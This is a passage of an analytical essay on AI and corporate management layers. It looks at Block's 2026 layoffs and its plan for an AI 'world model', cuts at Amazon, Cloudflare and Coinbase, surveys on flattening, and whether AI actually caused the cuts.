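In the second row, the span has narrowed by 9%, although no one's supervisor has changed. Since the table leaves out AI agents, each supervisor may still oversee as much work as before. The two-layer model also predicts a narrower span for a firm that has automated junior work but not yet changed the rest of its staff.

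If two of the nine juniors had become supervisors instead of leaving, the span would be 4.1, because each promotion moves one person from the supervised group to the supervisors. The small rise in promotions that Hosseini and Lichtinger found also pushes the span down.

The third row shows how a firm could cut both juniors and supervisors while keeping its average span almost the same as before AI. The firm has lost about a tenth of its juniors and two supervisors, also about a tenth, so someone who looked only at spans would miss the cuts.

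The US studies can't fill this gap because none of them records who reports to whom. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, "senior" covers everyone above the two lowest levels, including many people who manage nobody. Adopting firms have about 0.70 juniors for each senior employee, and a 9% fall in juniors would lower that to 0.64. This ratio measures the firm's mix of experience, and it would be the same whether the firm kept all its managers or replaced some with experienced specialists.

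A firm could lose a layer by Ewens and Giroud's measure without removing any managers, because they count every rank, from cashiers and drivers up to vice-presidents. This could happen if the firm stopped hiring into its lowest rank and the role eventually disappeared from employees' résumés. Readers can't tell from a lower count alone whether the missing rank was at the bottom or in the middle.

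*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Gallup's figures also show that the average number of people per manager rose in 2025. Both suggest that many firms have been cutting managers at least as fast as junior staff, but neither separates firms that did so because of AI from firms that did so to save money.

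## Companies that cut management layers and cited AI

A company's announcement of a reorganisation includes its stated reason, which payroll records and résumés don't. In 2025 and 2026, several large employers, most of them technology companies, cut managers and mentioned AI. Block went furthest, because its leaders published a plan for software to take over the coordination managers had done.

### Block's plan

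Block owns Square, a payment service for shops, and Cash App, a money app for consumers. In February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. According to Kurtenbach (2026), he told shareholders that AI tools "have changed what it means to build and run a company."

About five weeks later, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a Block board member and partner at the investment firm Sequoia, explained what would replace the old structure. They treat hierarchy as a way of passing on information. They argue that one leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organisation needs layers, and each layer slows information down. They give the information account of hierarchy and leave out the roles of expertise and monitoring.

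Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a record. Under the plan, AI would use these records to maintain a "world model" of the company, covering what teams are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going. Anyone could ask it questions instead of waiting for a manager to pass on the information. The AI would automate much of the manager's reporting and help everyone else do their jobs.

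The plan leaves three roles for people. Individual contributors do specialist work and make decisions within their own area. A "directly responsible individual" owns a problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days and can draw people from several teams to solve it. Player-coaches train colleagues while still writing code or designing products. Much of a middle manager's authority over priorities and resources would therefore go to the directly responsible individuals. Dorsey and Botha don't explain who would decide when two of them wanted the same engineers, or who would set pay.

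In an interview for Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, both men rejected the host's suggestion that AI would make most of the decisions. Dorsey said it would give people more context for theirs. But the plan goes further in one example, where the AI detects that a restaurant will soon run short of cash, assembles a loan with a suitable repayment schedule and offers it to the owner, without a product manager having decided to create that product. People would still make the ethical, unfamiliar and most dangerous decisions, but software would make some ordinary product decisions.

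### How flat Block has become

Dorsey measures progress by how many levels of hierarchy separate him from the employee furthest below him. In the interview, he said the number was "probably five" and that he wanted to reduce it to two or three by the end of 2026. Ideally, he added, all 6,000 employees would report directly to him.

He could have meant five levels of staff below him or five people in between. The table shows the span every manager would need on each reading if all spans were equal and only people were counted.

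| Dorsey's figure | Span, if he counts levels below him | Span, if he counts people in between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (at the time) | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 (target) | 18 | 8.5 |
| 2 (target) | 77 | 18 |
| Everyone reports to Dorsey | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Even the easier target of three layers requires spans to at least double. In an article by Goldman, the head of a training company estimates that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync. If AI removed all of those meetings and the rest of the job grew in proportion to the team, spans would widen by only 50%. Block therefore needs AI to take over much more than status meetings, or managers will have to give each person less attention.

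The cut doesn't seem to have removed a layer. Block had earlier capped its hierarchy at "me plus four", in Dorsey's words, which may be the same structure as his five levels, counted differently. If the number of levels stayed the same while staff fell from 10,000 to 6,000, the average manager would have had about a tenth fewer direct reports. At the time of the interview, individual contributors still reported to player-coaches. Dorsey expects that relationship to become a coaching assignment with no reporting line.

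### Results at Block

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its shareholder letter for the first quarter, reports that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live software as in January. Part of that increase could be because Block probably had fewer engineers by then. If their number fell by 40%, like the staff as a whole, total changes rose by only about half.

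Builderbot, an internal AI system at Block, was making 15% of the changes almost alone, and people decided only whether to release them. Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed over 90% of proposed changes. People still made the final decision, though the letter doesn't describe how closely they looked before approving.

At Block, problems after a software change were over 70% less frequent in the quarter of the layoffs than a year earlier. But nearly two-thirds of that quarter came before the layoffs, and Block partly credits a broader focus on reliability for the improvement.

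Block's profits have grown since. In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier and adjusted operating income rose 92%, to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) also mentions steady consumer spending.

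Lending can't quite be the whole explanation. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. If Block was saving at that full rate by the third quarter, the cuts would account for about half of the $442 million rise in adjusted operating income. But Block would save the pay of 4,000 people whether or not AI coordinates the remaining staff, so the profit figures are weak evidence that the new structure works.

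Block's spending on product development was 11% lower than a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). That is a much smaller drop than the one in staff. Perhaps most of the cuts were in other departments, or Block spent some of the savings on AI tools and higher pay.

The single large cut also didn't end layoffs, although Dorsey had argued in February that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On November 4, Block told more employees they would lose their jobs, according to Baller Alert, which cites messages seen by Business Insider. Block didn't disclose how many. The notice covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, and included changes to some reporting lines. Dorsey had already admitted in the interview that the first round included mistakes, and that he had kept some spare staff to allow for them.

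### Amazon, Cloudflare and Coinbase

In a September 2024 memo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked each major division to raise its number of individual contributors per manager by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. A division with six contributors per manager would move to about seven and need 13% fewer managers for the same number of contributors. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, describes this as part of a push for a leaner company that is ready for AI.

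In late 2025, Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs to "reduce bureaucracy" and "remove organizational layers" (Fortune, 2026). The number of jobs cut doesn't show whether the ratio of staff to managers changed. If a division with six staff per manager dismisses one manager for every six other employees, it keeps the same ratio.

Amazon is a clearer example of a company removing managers than of AI replacing them, because the role of AI is much vaguer there than at Block. Amazon wanted faster decisions and more ownership among the people closest to the work, but it didn't name a system that would take over the departing managers' duties. Soon after the announcement, Jassy told investors that the reason for the cuts was culture, and that neither finances nor AI was really behind them, at least for the time being.

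Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the vast majority of those who left were "measurers". According to Goldman, he meant middle managers and people in finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. Cloudflare kept what he called builders and sellers, and Prince said it had a record number of open positions. Cutting measurers fits the monitoring account of hierarchy, but the category is so wide that the 20% figure doesn't show how many managers Cloudflare removed.

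According to Fortune's *Block*, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase laid off 14% of its staff in May 2026 and replaced managers with "player-coaches", a term also used at Block.

### Companies that went back

The payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm partly reversing an AI-led change. In 2024, it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The case is a warning about quality, but it shows little about management layers because the AI had taken over front-line work.

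Most firms that reversed a flattening did so before generative AI. Brian Halligan, who interviewed Dorsey for Sequoia, abolished titles and organisation charts at his software company, HubSpot, when it was about four years old. Employees hated the change, and he restored both after nine months. Dorsey and Botha also cite the music service Spotify, which returned to more conventional management as it grew, and the shoe retailer Zappos, which many employees left when it abolished management titles.

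Halligan and Dorsey both conclude that these companies lacked a system that could carry the information managers used to carry. That may be true of Spotify, but it fits HubSpot less well, because Halligan recalls people objecting to the loss of the structure, not work going wrong for lack of information. Titles mark status and give people something to aim for, as in the incentive account of hierarchy, and a world model would not replace those functions.

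### What the surveys asked

In Korn Ferry's survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide, 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers. This is a share of employees, and the share of companies could be very different. For example, if one of ten companies employs 410 of their 1,000 workers and is the only one to remove a layer, 41% of employees can truthfully report a cut even though 90% of the companies made none.

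An employee may also be describing a change in her own department without knowing whether the company added managers elsewhere. AI agents are an unlikely explanation for many of the answers, since Korn Ferry was already reporting the decline of middle management in 2025. Goldman's article cites the 41% but describes the flattening linked to AI as far from mainstream and concentrated in technology-minded companies.

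Gallup found that the average US team grew by 1.2 people in 2025, while the median hardly moved. A few drastic reorganisations could explain this. If four in every 100 managers went from teams of six to teams of 36, the average would rise by that much, but the typical manager's team would stay the same size.

*How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports the most recent of these surveys, in which the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 775 leaders in several countries about the effects of AI. Thirty-eight percent expected fewer middle managers, 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders, and 4% expected cuts among top executives.

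These are expectations, mostly about other people's jobs. Eva Selenko, a professor of work psychology quoted by Nolan, thinks those at the top won't give up power even if AI could do part of their work. The 4% may therefore reflect who controls the reorganisation as much as what AI can do.

Some consultants expect the middle layer of firms to grow. Nick South of Boston Consulting Group told Nolan that AI agents will take over execution first, and that the layer of people who direct them "will need to be bigger than it is today." A partner at McKinsey described a client where two or three people can manage 50 to 100 agents. Those people would appear in payroll data as employees with no subordinates.

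Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, expects company charts to eventually include AI agents, and said she had heard of a couple of companies already doing this, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*. Paul Cheek of MIT wants charts to also record which systems each person or AI agent can use, which budgets they can spend from and which decisions they can make. He told Stoller (2026), in *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, that he had not yet found a company with such a chart. It would clarify who is responsible for decisions about AI, which the Conference Board found was often inconsistent or unclear.

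### Did AI cause the cuts?

Block was shrinking and reorganising well before the tools that Dorsey credits appeared. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when he wrote that the company had grown far faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert. In July 2024, Dorsey announced that Block would replace its separate business units with company-wide functions such as engineering (Fortune, 2024).

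Another cut was already under way in early 2026. Less than three weeks before the company announced more than 4,000 job cuts, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff, or about 1,100 people, could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. If the announced total included them, as much as a quarter of the cut may have been coming anyway.

Block also faced financial pressure. Dorsey said the business was strong, but Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) points out that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged. AI can add to such pressure because it is expensive. The finance chief of the software company Synopsys told Rogelberg that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't." A company might dismiss managers to pay for AI, even if the AI does none of their work.

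Investors also gave Block a good reason to talk about AI, as its shares rose more than 20% in early trading the morning after the announcement. By contrast, Robinhood, another financial technology company, cut 10% of its staff in June without mentioning AI, and its chief executive described the aim as staying lean, according to *Robinhood to cut 10% of staff, doesn't mention AI as a factor* (Pizzolato, 2026).

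Block has since gained a commercial interest in crediting AI for its cuts. In August, Dorsey said that other businesses could copy Block's strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). By November, Block was selling Builderlab, a platform based on the AI tools it had built for itself. Customers are more likely to buy Builderlab if they believe those tools allowed Block to become much smaller.

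Still, AI was probably more than an excuse. Dorsey says that models improved sharply in December 2025 and could suddenly work with large, old codebases. When his team returned from the holidays, they all agreed that they wouldn't build the company at its current size if they were starting again. The February cut was about four times as large as either of the earlier two, and lower costs alone don't explain why Block made it then.

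Dorsey's team at Block set the number by estimating the fewest people it would need to keep services running, satisfy regulators and grow, then adding a margin for mistakes. The process took less than three weeks. Dorsey doesn't describe anyone measuring how much coordination AI had already taken over from managers. When he and Botha published their plan in March, they said the transition was in its early stages, and Dorsey called the predictive part of the world model a research bet.

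So the managers left before the system meant to replace them was finished. Better coding tools may well have persuaded Block that it needed fewer engineers, and a company with fewer engineers needs fewer managers. The world model can have caused the cuts only through what Dorsey expected it to do, much as some firms may have stopped hiring juniors in anticipation of AI. Both Block and Amazon had already wanted fewer layers.

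### What a system built on company records can see

The argument for flatter companies doesn't depend on why these companies made their cuts. If AI can read everything a company writes down, a senior manager no longer has to rely on a chain of people to learn what is happening. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that chief executives now "know things as fast as anyone in the team" and don't need a translator. Dorsey would extend this to Block's board, whose members could query the world model between quarterly meetings.

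Each manager who passes on a report can leave out bad news. An AI system that reads the original code and messages could reduce this distortion. It can also detect that two teams are building the same thing when neither team's manager knows about the other team.

But such a system contains only what people record. If an engineer doubts a deadline and tells only her manager over coffee, the world model will contain the deadline but not her doubt. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that the model can't perceive trust, cultural context and "the feeling in a room", among other things, and they rely on employees to supply them. In a conventional company, her manager can pass the doubt on to someone with the authority to act. Without a permanent middle layer, that depends on whether the engineer records her doubt or takes it to someone more senior.

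People may also change what they write once they know that it affects budgets and careers. Botha describes the system as "ground truth", free of the politics of a hierarchy. That description is most plausible for payments and tested code. Plans and progress reports are people's accounts of their own work, so a team that wants more engineers has the same reason to exaggerate as a plant manager who wants a bigger budget. AI can compare the team's report with other records, which makes some exaggeration harder, but staff can learn what the system rewards.

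Better information doesn't settle who gains authority. Earlier technologies moved decisions down when they informed local staff and up when they made headquarters easier to reach, and Block's world model is meant to do both. It lets an engineer act without asking, but it also lets Dorsey see what she is doing and step in. He told Sequoia that his most consistent mistake had been delegating too much, and described his future role as an extra checkpoint on whether everyone else is keeping the company on course.
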